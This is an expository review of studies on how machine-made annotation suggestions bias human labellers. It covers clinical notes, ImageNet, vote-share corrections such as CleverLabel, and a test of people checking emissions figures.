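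The guidelines for texts like these may need more work than the labels. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among their three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

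## Experts marking up medical text

Medical notes are full of shorthand. "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), multiple sclerosis, medical student or mental status, and it takes medical training to tell which one a doctor meant. People with that training seem well placed to catch a wrong suggestion, because it clashes with what they already know. They may also be more sceptical of software than other annotators. Their time is expensive, so saving it is worth more.

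To annotate a medical note, an annotator usually marks a span, a stretch of words that names something such as a disease or a drug, and then labels it. Software that suggests annotations can mark the wrong span, choose the wrong label, or miss a term.

### The favourable results

Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development*, tested two dictionary-based methods for marking diagnoses, signs and symptoms in 900 clinical trial announcements and 1,655 clinical notes. Pre-annotation saved time in every experiment, between 2.89% and 29.1% per term, and neither the annotators' performance nor their agreement with each other fell.

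Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014) followed this with 1,400 trial announcements in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*. Kuo, Huh and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, quote the results as a time saving of 13.85% to 21.5% per term and agreement of 93.4% to 95.5%, again with no loss of performance. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that pre-annotation also made two annotators faster at marking identifying details in pathology reports, with little difference in quality.

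We would expect this if trained people correct the machine. But Lingren and colleagues looked for bias as lower agreement or lower performance, and bias need not lower either. Annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion agree with each other, as the parser experiments showed. Steady performance is better evidence than agreement, but an overall score can stay steady even when annotators do worse on the items that the software missed, as with faces in video.

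Kuo and colleagues' own experiment also favoured pre-annotation. A physician and a graduate student scored an F1 of 0.90 with CLEAN, a tool that supplies pre-annotations, and 0.82 with BRAT, a widely used annotation tool. However, the physician who made the gold standard had used CLEAN with the same pre-annotations, so any error he or she accepted counted as correct. The annotators also worked on different notes with each tool. The software alone, scored note by note, reached 0.79 on the CLEAN notes and 0.70 on the BRAT notes, so the CLEAN notes may have been easier.

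### Poor suggestions for hiding patients' identities

South, Mowery and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface*. Seven trained annotators marked names, dates and other identifying details in 1,535 sample medical documents. Each worked through 15 batches, seven with suggestions and eight without, assigned at random.

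The suggestions came from a program trained on records from the US veterans' health service. On those records it had found 92% of the identifying details, and 86% of its marks had been right. On the new documents it found only 20%, and most of its 8,181 suggestions were wrong. A common mistake was treating the surname in a medical term, such as "Foley" in "Foley catheter", as a person's name.

| | Precision, unaided | Precision, with suggestions | Recall, unaided | Recall, with suggestions |
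|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 91% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Dates | 95% | 93% | 86% | 84% |
| Streets and cities | 92% | 50% | 88% | 92% |
| Patients' names | 98% | 85% | 95% | 78% |
| Names of other people | 80% | 6% | 50% | 69% |

The figure for "other people" (anyone except patients, relatives and health workers) was 6% even though annotators apparently deleted most of the wrong suggestions. The gold standard had only 15 such names, but the program had wrongly suggested 2,237 medical terms as names of this kind. By a rough calculation, annotators must have deleted more than nine in ten of those. Because there were so many, even this low undercorrection rate left about 170 in place, far more than the number of real names.

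Some of the lost recall for patients' names came from marks that covered only part of a name. If partly marked names count as found, annotators missed 4% of patients' names unaided and 9% with suggestions. The difference is worrying in a task meant to protect patients, though it is based on a small number of names.

The main objections to the favourable studies do not apply to these results. The same people worked with and without suggestions, and the batches with suggestions were chosen at random. The gold standard drew on labels from both conditions, which should have favoured the suggestions, but the results were still worse with them. Agreement between annotators also fell from 75% to 66%, presumably because different annotators overlooked different mistakes. The suggestions saved almost no time, as annotators took 13.6 seconds per mark with them and 13.7 without.

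The result applies to a program badly matched to its material, and South and colleagues don't claim more. The batches with suggestions also had a second aid. When an annotator marked a term, it offered the same label wherever the same words appeared again. This simple form of label propagation produced only 16 wrong marks, and marks made with it took about five seconds each. But annotators used it for fewer than 4% of their marks, so it can hardly have changed the overall result.

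### Choosing from ten labels

For *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues recruited 18 people with clinical training for about eight hours of work each. Four had graduated from medical school, and the other 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. They had to mark every clinical term in a set of hospital notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a medical vocabulary.

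In the first stage, participants marked the terms themselves. Five had to search the vocabulary for every label. For the others, the tool listed ten likely labels as soon as they highlighted a term, and they could search if none fitted. Six of these participants saw the normal list, which contained a correct label 83% of the time. The other seven saw a weakened list, from which the researchers had randomly removed some correct labels, lowering the figure to 73%.

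| | Right label in the list | Model failed to find it | Researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people with the weakened list searched | 17% | 82% | 73% |
| Terms found and labelled correctly, weakened list | – | 48% | 53% |
| Same, no list | – | 52% | 76% |

(The scores in the middle column are medians and those on the right are averages.)

People with a list took a median of three seconds to label a term, half as long as people without one. When the model failed by itself, people with a list usually searched, and did about as well as those without one. This is good evidence that experts correct the machine. Unlike the experiment with customer messages, it includes an unaided baseline.

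People searched less often for the removed labels and got 23 percentage points fewer of these terms right than people without a list. Some chose "ultrasonography" for "echo" when a search would have found "echocardiogram". Levy and colleagues think participants had learned which terms the model could handle, and trusted it when a term looked like one of those. If so, their skill at catching errors would depend partly on knowing this model's weaknesses, and an update that changed its mistakes could make them worse at it for a while. But random removals leave no pattern to learn, so the experiment may overstate the harm from a real model's errors.

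### Terms that the machine left unmarked

In the second stage, three people again marked every term themselves, now with the list of labels to help. The others received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the terms. They could accept a suggestion with one click, change its label or delete it. (The groups add up to 17 people, not 18.)

The experts in Levy and colleagues' study accepted correct suggestions more than 99% of the time. The median participant accepted 17% of the incorrect ones. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference. One group also received suggestions on words that needed no mark, such as "sister", and kept a third of them. Nobody outside that group marked any of the examples given in the paper, so the suggestions almost certainly caused those errors.

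Some of the wrong labels that people accepted are hard to explain except by the tool's suggestions, although Levy and colleagues don't report how often unaided people chose the same ones. For a patient with a persistent cough, the tool suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. The screen showed the label's category, and the definition was one click away. This looks more like bias than sensible reliance, since the participants had the knowledge and the information to reject the label.

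The larger problem was the terms without a suggestion. The median participant with suggestions marked 58% of them, compared with 74% for those without. Levy and colleagues' percentages translate roughly into these numbers for the 449 terms in the notes:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly, of 290 terms with a right suggestion | 249 | 287 |
| Marked, of 108 terms with no suggestion | 80 | 63 |

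Annotators who saw suggestions marked about 38 more of the terms the machine had correctly suggested, but missed about 17 more of those it had left unmarked. Their overall recall was slightly higher, so a test only for lower performance, like the one in Lingren and colleagues, could easily have missed the harm. Those 17 terms may matter more than the 38 for training a model, because the software doesn't yet detect them and a model trained on the finished notes would learn to keep leaving them out.

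Three people are a small baseline, but Levy and colleagues could also compare each participant with his or her own first stage. On the kinds of terms that the software leaves unmarked, the scores of people who now had suggestions fell by an average of 12 percentage points, and only one of them improved. The scores of the three without suggestions rose by 4 points, so fatigue or harder notes are unlikely to explain the drop. The experiment on faces in video lacked this comparison.

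The participants didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, they all said the suggestions had made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated." That person's recall on the remaining terms had fallen from 63% to 37%.

They also thought the suggestions saved a lot of time. A correct suggestion cut the median time to label a term from seven seconds to five, but when the suggested label was wrong, labeling took about five seconds longer than starting from scratch. On those figures, suggestions save time only if more than about 70% are right, compared with the one in five estimated from Nathan Beck's image experiment. The true threshold is probably lower, because these timings leave out finding the term.

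### Whether the most skilled are safer

Levy and colleagues found no link between people's skill in the first stage and how well they resisted wrong suggestions in the second. The person who accepted the fewest wrong labels (8%) had scored below average for their group, and the person who accepted the most (58%) had scored above average for theirs. First-stage scores were also unrelated to how far people's recall fell on the unmarked terms.

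This is weak evidence that hiring the best annotators won't protect a project from wrong suggestions. Only about 14 people had suggestions, and only five of those saw the wrongly marked words, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly strong link. The participants also all had similar training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an experienced specialist would resist wrong suggestions better than a third-year student, or whether either would do better than someone with no medical training.

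### Suggestions on a task without clear answers

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) studies a task on which experts often disagree. University students had diagnosed a fictional patient, or worked out why a fictional pupil was misbehaving, and written a short account of their reasoning. Experts then marked where each student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. The model that suggested labels was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63 for the medical texts and 0.55 for the teaching texts.

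Schulz and colleagues studied five medical experts and four teaching experts, all of whom had annotated earlier texts without suggestions. They then gave suggestions to three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts, while the others annotated the same new texts without them. The next table shows how much more the experts with suggestions agreed with the model than the others did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

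| | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone saw suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| While they saw suggestions | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| In the first phase without them again | +0.07 | +0.02 |

The two groups were similar at the start, so this is fairly good evidence that the suggestions made people's labels more like the model's. In medicine the effect continued after the suggestions stopped, perhaps because the experts had learned some of the model's labelling patterns.

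Schulz and colleagues call the bias from suggestions negligible. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with experts who didn't about as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other. This comparison is a much better test than measuring agreement among people who all saw the same suggestions, and it makes a large bias unlikely. But a moderate bias would be hard to detect because the experts disagreed so much even without suggestions. Each control group also had only two people, and in one phase a single medical expert's unusual labels sharply reduced agreement in that group.

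The suggestions seemed to save time. Compared with their own earlier speed, medical experts worked 35% faster with suggestions and 21% faster without them. For teaching experts, the gains were 20% and 11%.

Schulz and colleagues also gave each expert suggestions from a personal model trained on that expert's own earlier labels. Agreement among the experts who received suggestions fell, which the researchers attribute to the different models influencing them in different directions. If so, some of the agreement under the shared model came from its influencing everyone in the same direction.

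### Retraining on accepted labels

Schulz and colleagues also simulated a model that learns as annotation proceeds. It reached an F1 of 0.5 after 70 medical texts and 0.6 after 270, so a project could start showing suggestions quite early. But the simulation used labels the experts had made before seeing any suggestions, so it measures how fast such a model improves, not whether accepted errors build up over successive rounds of training.

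Researchers could test this with the data from the main experiment. They could train one model on the labels of the experts who saw suggestions and another on the labels of those who didn't, using the same texts, and then compare both models' output with labels from new experts who work from scratch. They shouldn't use the published gold standard for this comparison, because it is based on majority votes and discussion, and in medicine the three experts with suggestions could outvote the two without.

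*A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* describes models that suggested labels for hospital records and were repeatedly retrained on the newly annotated documents. An experienced annotator then revised all 2,000 documents. In *Granular by design*, clinical staff corrected machine-made labels for medications, and a pharmacist with more than ten years of clinical experience reviewed the result.

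A senior reviewer can catch many mistakes but also starts from a page the machine has already marked, and Levy's participants were worst at noticing labels missing from such a page. If the reviewer annotated a small random sample of documents from scratch, before seeing anyone else's labels, the project could find out how many terms the other annotators had missed.

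## Confirming a proposed name for an object in an image

The medical annotators could search a whole vocabulary when none of the ten suggested labels fitted, but people who label images often see only one name and decide whether it applies. When asked "Is this a Norfolk terrier?", they only have to decide whether that name is good enough, without weighing it against other names as they would have to if asked "What is this?" For a small brown dog, "Norfolk terrier", "Norwich terrier" and "cairn terrier" might each seem good enough.

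### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. The standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how ImageNet's makers labelled the images. They entered each class name into several search engines and collected the results, so every image had a proposed label, the search term, before anyone looked at it. Mechanical Turk workers then saw a set of these images with a definition of the class, and picked out the ones that contained the object. The makers kept an image if a convincing majority picked it, and required more votes for difficult classes, perhaps five for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat.

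The makers put the accuracy of the labels at 99.7%. In one check, they found five errors in 1,500 test images. But checking whether a label fits the image, like the original question, can miss a label that fits better.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked both kinds of question about 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Nobody can easily choose among 1,000 classes, so they first collected about 14 possible labels for each image: ImageNet's own label and the top five guesses of ten classifiers. They then proceeded in three steps:

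1. Workers answered the original yes/no question for each possible label separately.
2. The researchers kept the labels that workers had accepted most often, usually fewer than five per image.
3. New workers saw these labels side by side, chose one for each object in the image, and said which object was the main one.

For nearly 40% of the images, workers who judged each label separately accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's label. Even when an image showed a single object, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it. Workers who saw the labels side by side chose far fewer, so asking about each label separately, rather than workers' ignorance, caused much of the confusion.

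The side-by-side answers also showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most workers named a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. For example, ImageNet uses the label "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, for pictures in which the military uniform is more prominent. The label is correct, but many people would say that another describes the picture better.

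Workers' choice of main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80% of all images. The labels on the other 20% aren't necessarily wrong, because ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier and untrained workers can't tell them all apart. A search engine that finds a photograph on a breeder's website may well supply the right breed. In that case the worker's confirmation adds little, and the label's accuracy depends on the search result.

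For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed five people up to eight possible labels for an image at once. Judged alone, "quill" had seemed a reasonable label for a picture of a feather boa, and "passenger car" for one of a school bus. About 29% of the images they re-annotated either contained several objects or belonged to a class with a near-duplicate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". For animals, they counted ImageNet's label as a sixth vote because it often drew on expert websites. They also kept the original label without review on about half of the validation images, where all their classifiers agreed with it. Because classifiers learn from ImageNet's labels, this could preserve an error that affects a whole class.

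Classifiers learn patterns in the labelling procedure. Most ImageNet pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label on about 30% of them. Two leading classifiers matched it on 71%. They had apparently learned which of several correct labels was probably the search term. Newer taggers may similarly have learned the tendencies of the tagger used to build the Penn Treebank.

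*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an overview of such re-examinations, estimates label errors in the validation set at about 20%, compared with the makers' 0.3%. Part of the gap comes from stricter definitions of an error. The re-examinations don't isolate the errors that the proposed label caused, because Tsipras's and Beyer's workers also chose from lists that machines had helped to make.

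### Estimating how readily people say yes

A blurred photograph may have no single right label, so some projects ask several people and record the share of votes for each label, such as 60% for "copepod" and 40% for "bubble". These shares are called a soft label. Machine suggestions make collecting many votes less work, but they also change the shares.

Schmarje, Santarossa and colleagues (2021), in *A data-centric approach for improving ambiguous labels*, had three annotators label each of four collections of images, with and without suggestions. With the researchers' own suggestion method, annotators worked 2.4 times as fast on average and were more consistent when they labelled the same images again. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, used data from that experiment to measure the bias that suggestions introduce, and developed a correction for it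 called CleverLabel.

| Average share of votes for the suggested class | Without suggestion | With suggestion | With suggestion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| Turkeys, injured or not | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| Fibres in mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% |

The correction starts from a simple model of how people respond to a suggestion:

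A = δ + (0.99 − δ) × P

Here P is the share of annotators who would choose the class without a suggestion, and A is the share who choose it when the tool suggests it. The 0.99 allows for occasional slips. We can rearrange the formula as A = 0.99P + δ(1 − P), which means that nearly everyone who would have chosen the class anyway accepts it, and so does a fraction δ of everyone else.

CleverLabel runs this backwards:

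1. Count the share of votes for the suggested class, A.
2. Calculate P = (A − δ) / (0.99 − δ). If the result is below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1.
3. Divide the remaining share, 1 − P, among the other classes in proportion to their votes.

Suppose 20 people see a photograph of a dog with the suggested label "terrier". Thirteen accept it, five choose "spaniel" and two choose "poodle". If δ is 0.3, the corrected share for "terrier" is (0.65 − 0.3) / (0.99 − 0.3) = 0.51.

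| | Terrier | Spaniel | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Corrected, δ = 0.1 | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Corrected, δ = 0.3 | 51% | 35% | 14% |

The result depends heavily on δ, which Schmarje and colleagues estimated at 0.10 for everyday photographs, 0.22 for turkeys, 0.36 for mouse bone and 0.58 for plankton. By the plankton estimate, people who would not have chosen the suggested class accepted it more than half the time. The average excess for plankton was still under six percentage points, because most people would have chosen the suggested class anyway.

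The value of δ is unknown at the start of a new project, so the researchers used a cautious 0.1 for the correction in most of their tests. This helps explain why the correction removed only a fifth of the excess for plankton. They also tried a quick way to estimate δ, in which one of them judged 20 doubtful suggestions per collection. The estimates were too low, probably because this person knew about the effect, so the researchers multiplied them by 1.3. When every suggestion was plainly wrong, the same person accepted none, except with plankton. δ therefore probably depends on who is answering and how good the other suggestions are, as well as on the images.

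### What the tests show

CleverLabel's second part, class blending, doesn't depend on the suggestion. It takes 75% of the label from the corrected votes and 25% from the typical votes for images of the leading class. Among the everyday photographs, images that most people call a cat get 87.5% of their votes for "cat" on average. If everyone who sees an image says "cat", the blended label is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 87.5% ≈ 97% cat.

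The next table compares the two parts. The scores are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the estimated shares are from the reference shares, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Votes per image | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction only | 1.22 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Blending only | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Both, δ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Both, δ estimated for each collection | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

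With ten votes or fewer, adding bias correction to blending does not improve results. One reason may be that this measure heavily penalises a share of zero for a class that some people would choose. Such zeros are common with three votes, and blending fills in many of them. Bias correction starts to help at about 20 votes, far more than most projects collect.

These votes came from simulated annotators who followed the same acceptance formula that the correction reverses. The paper's headline result also relies on annotators simulated this way. In it, a network trained on CleverLabel's output came up to 29.8% closer to the reference shares than the best earlier method, at 30% lower cost. The result assumes, too, that suggestions make people ten times as fast, about four times the speedup in the 2021 experiment.

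The researchers checked the formula against real answers, and it reproduced the pattern of acceptances and rejections much better than a model in which suggestions had no effect. They also corrected real votes, up to 12 per image. The corrected labels were often slightly worse than labels from the same number of votes without suggestions, but the votes without suggestions had an advantage because the researchers drew them directly from the reference shares. If suggestions double the speed, five votes with them take about as long as two or three without, which makes the comparison more favourable to CleverLabel.

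### Answers with and without a proposed class

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, applied CleverLabel on a larger scale. They re-annotated all or part of four datasets used to test object detectors: KITTI and Cityscapes, which show street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which show everyday scenes. Most of the errors they found were objects that had not been labeled. By their broader count, COCO's 5,000 validation images had 16,219 missing boxes and 254 boxes with the wrong class.

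At least 11 annotators looked at each object in a box and answered a question of the form "Is the object in the box a car?" If the answer was no, they chose another class or "can't solve". The proposed class came from people who had marked all objects of a given class in an earlier stage, but it could influence later annotators in the same way as a machine's suggestion.

To measure this influence, 11 annotators named objects without being shown a proposed class. They labelled 1,000 objects from each of KITTI, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, and 1,000 from each of 11 categories in COCO. The table shows some of the results.

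| Average share of votes for the proposed class | Not shown | Shown | Shown, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The difference is almost 17 points for kitchen objects but slightly negative for people and for KITTI. This makes sense if a proposed class matters mainly when the object is hard to name. An annotator could mistake a half-hidden bowl for a cup but would rarely mistake another object for a person.

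The proposed class may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers also mixed objects of all classes in the task without it, to keep annotators from repeating the same answer. Mixing the objects while still showing a proposed class would separate the two effects and might reduce the bias with little extra effort.

Annotators took about twice as long to name objects without a proposed class. At the study's average times, collecting 11 answers for every box in the four collections takes about 1,360 hours with a proposed class. Dropping the proposed class would have added roughly another 1,360 hours to a project with a budget of 5,000 hours.

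Penquitt and colleagues instead used the sample to tune a correction for each collection and COCO category. They tried 370 settings on half of the objects and kept the one that brought the votes closest to those collected without a proposed class. Where the excess was largest, a simpler version called "CleverLabel Lite" worked best. It multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor, such as 0.5, and rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

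For kitchen objects, the correction removed 57% of the average excess but reduced the distance between the two sets of votes for each object by only about 9%. Some of that distance would remain without any bias, because two groups of 11 people rarely vote identically. Even so, the correction works better for the average than for individual objects. These figures include the objects used for tuning, so they may be slightly too favourable.

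For some collections, the tuned method skipped the correction when the proposed class's share of the votes was below a threshold. The threshold was 50% for Cityscapes and 20% to 80% for the COCO categories that used one. The researchers reason that so much disagreement already shows real ambiguity, and that a correction might go too far. But under CleverLabel's formula, a suggestion adds most to a class's share when few people would have chosen that class without it. With δ at 0.3, the correction would lower a share of 40% to 14%, while skipping it leaves the share at 40%.

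The researchers also tried Dirichlet smoothing, which adds a small amount to every class so that none has a share of zero, but rejected it because it softened even unanimous votes. With nine classes and 0.1 added to each, a class that everyone chose would keep only 1.1 / 1.9 = 58%. The bias correction leaves a unanimous vote at 100%, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The 58% figure also comes from treating 11 votes as one. Adding 0.1 to each class's vote count would give 11.1 / 11.9 = 93%.

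### Averages, unanimous votes and lone annotators

Correcting vote shares works best on totals. Suppose one person labels each of 1,000 images, 80% of the suggestions would have been chosen anyway, and δ is 0.3. The formula predicts 852 acceptances, about 60 of them due to the suggestions. Correcting the total gives the right figure of 800. A project that only needs to know how often a class occurs could therefore use the correction with one answer per image.

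But the correction doesn't identify which 60 labels to change. When an image has only one annotator, the share of votes for "terrier" is 100% if they accept the label and 0% if they reject it, both before and after the correction. Blending would lower the 100% somewhat, but by the same amount for a clear photograph as for a blurred one.

A unanimous vote from a few annotators can be almost as uninformative. If half of all annotators would choose the suggested class for a plankton image unaided, three unaided annotators would all choose it only 12.5% of the time. With the suggestion and a δ of 0.58, all three would choose it about 48% of the time, and the correction would leave the class's share of the vote at 100% in each of those cases. If 11 annotators saw the suggestion, they would all choose the class only about 7% of the time.

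The correction is also meant to recover the labels people would have chosen on their own, and those aren't always right. If a search engine has found the correct breed of terrier but untrained workers would have guessed another, removing the search engine's influence makes the label worse.

Schmarje and colleagues advise projects that can't accept any bias to use suggestions only if they make annotation more than about three times as fast. Otherwise, they recommend collecting votes without suggestions and applying only class blending. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) also recommends only class blending for such votes. Neither the 2.4-fold gain in the 2021 experiment nor the twofold gain in the 2026 study would meet the speed threshold.

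## Checking emissions figures taken from company reports

CleverLabel estimates how readily people accept a class they would not have chosen, but not why. Jacob Beck and colleagues tested whether acceptance depends on the effort of correcting, first impressions, pay, or attitudes to AI. In their experiment, 2,784 people each checked ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted the errors.

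### Checking earlier answers in survey research

The idea behind the experiment comes from survey research, where one person often checks another's work. For example, one coder assigns an occupation code to a job description, and a second coder reviews it. Survey researchers call this dependent verification because the second coder sees the first one's answer. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that the second coders missed at least half of the errors.

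The same thing happens with address lists. Before a household survey, fieldworkers called listers may walk through an area to update an existing list. In Lyberg's experiments, they added only 81% of the homes missing from the list. Eckman and Kreuter (2011), in *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, compared repeated listings of the same areas and found that listers tended not to add missing homes or delete wrong entries. These failures match the omission and commission errors of automation bias, although the listers started from an address list rather than a machine's output.

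The usual remedy is independent verification, where a second person works without seeing the first person's answer. It finds more errors but costs more, and the second person also makes mistakes. According to the dissertation *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and their Effects on Survey Estimates*, even two well-trained, experienced listers produce different lists of the same areas.

Lyberg and colleagues explain the tendency to confirm with four principles: people save mental effort, rely on shortcuts, are swayed by how much they like or trust a source, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Jacob Beck and colleagues turned the first three into hypotheses about AI suggestions and added another hypothesis about pay.

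### Ten tables and eight conditions

Each screen showed a table from a company report and one figure to check, such as 533 for the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain. A correct figure also had to meet rules printed at the bottom of the screen. For example, it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Participants saw three screens of instructions and two examples before they started.

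The researchers randomly varied three things:

| | Half of the participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions | All right | All wrong |
| To reject a figure | Mark it as incorrect | Mark it and type the right one |
| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

The combinations make eight conditions, with about 350 people in each. Everyone earned £1.95 for the task.

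The other seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results. Participants averaged about 67%, compared with the 43% they would have scored by accepting all seven and the 57% by rejecting them all.

### The effort of correcting

People who had to type the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than people who only had to mark the error. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, or about one extra correct answer for every seven people. This difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics.

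Jacob Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the regression results for an earlier version of the study. They allow a rough estimate of how having to type a correction affects someone who would otherwise misjudge a third of the wrong figures and a third of the right ones, which is close to the average. Averaged over the other conditions, this requirement raises undercorrection from 33% to about 38% and lowers overcorrection from 33% to about 27%. For every five people, one more error is accepted and one fewer right figure is rejected.

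The obvious explanation is that people made fewer corrections to avoid extra work. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) compared survey answers with administrative records and found that respondents answered strategically to shorten the interview. But people also had to find a correction before they could type it, and some may have realised while looking that the suggested figure was right. This could explain why overcorrection fell, but it is unlikely to explain why undercorrection rose. To isolate the effect of effort, researchers could ask everyone to type the figure they believe is right, whether or not they agree with the suggestion.

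Jacob Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, much as Meta does with SAM 3's masks. The first group would probably reject more correct figures, but the second could restore them. Accepting a wrong figure is more serious, because nobody may look at it again. Another option is to require some effort to accept a suggestion too, as Berzak's team did by having reviewers delete a "#" sign to approve a word.

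### First impressions and pay

Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven. Jacob Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm views about AI, or may have judged each figure separately. Some may also have missed the early errors, since they apparently got no feedback.

The result may not apply to longer jobs. Ten tables took about nine minutes on average. Levy's medical annotators worked for about eight hours and seemed to learn which terms their model could handle.

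The bonus had no clear effect either. The chance of winning it was one in ten, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4% of the basic pay. A larger or more certain bonus might have done more, but it would not have helped people who were already trying and had misunderstood a rule.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation. Only 1,230 of them went on to do the task, so the study has attitude data for 44% of its participants. People with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures, rejected fewer of the right ones, and were less accurate overall.

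The abstract of the 2025 version describes this as "dangerous overreliance" and says attitudes predict performance more strongly than any other factor, including demographics. The version that Beck and colleagues published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 drops the phrase "dangerous overreliance" but keeps the claim about attitudes. The regression in the thesis doesn't support either very well. The table applies the regression results to the same average person as before.

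| | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Had to type corrections | 38% | 27% | 67% |
| More favourable half on AI, compared with the less favourable half | 41% | 31% | 64% |
| Black, compared with Asian American | 51% | 30% | 59% |
| Slower three quarters, compared with the fastest quarter | 21% | 37% | 73% |

A favourable attitude is associated with about one extra accepted error for every three people, but ethnicity and time spent on the task both have larger coefficients. The comparison is rough because it depends on how the researchers divided people into groups. The later version splits attitudes into quarters, and the difference between the top and bottom quarters could be larger than the difference between the two halves.

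None of these characteristics was randomly assigned. People who are sceptical of AI may also be more careful, or more used to reading tables. Differences by ethnicity may likewise reflect things the regression leaves out, such as education. The study therefore can't show that making annotators more sceptical would make them more accurate.

Participants who had not taken the survey were about as inaccurate as those who liked AI. They may have liked AI too, or they may have differed in another way. For example, the people who came back for a second task may have been more conscientious.

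The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong and a general tendency to reject therefore helped. By the estimates in the table, people who like AI accept about 8 more of every 100 wrong figures than sceptics do, but reject about 3 fewer of every 100 right ones. If more than about three quarters of the suggestions were right, people who like AI would be at least as accurate as sceptics. Sceptical annotators might still catch more errors in a project like that, but they would also reject more right figures.

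### Which errors people caught

| Suggested figure | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: altered digits | 82% |
| Wrong: taken from another year or scope | about 77% |
| Wrong: breaks an annotation rule | 31% |
| Right: BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions | 21% |

The company with Scope 3 emissions of 533 tonnes in 2020 had emitted 869 tonnes in 2019. A suggestion of 553 for 2020 would be the first kind of error, which a participant could catch by noticing that 553 isn't in the table. A suggestion of 869 would be the second kind, and because that number is in the table, the participant would also have to check the column heading. To catch the third kind, the participant has to know that a figure in the right place may still not count, for instance because it covers only part of the company.

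The BlackBerry figure was right, but participants needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The market-based method uses the emissions of the suppliers from which the company buys its electricity. The location-based method uses the average for the local grid. A company on a coal-heavy grid that buys only wind power can therefore correctly report two very different figures.

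The low scores on rules probably reflect real difficulty. The tables and their gold standard come from a collection of 139 company reports that Beck, Steinberg and colleagues assembled with the help of seven non-expert annotators (*Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, 2025). The annotators attended two training meetings and did test annotations in between, but 56 of the reports still had to go to experts because the annotators disagreed or were unsure. Two pairs of experts then disagreed about 28 of those. The participants in the later experiment had only a few screens of instructions.

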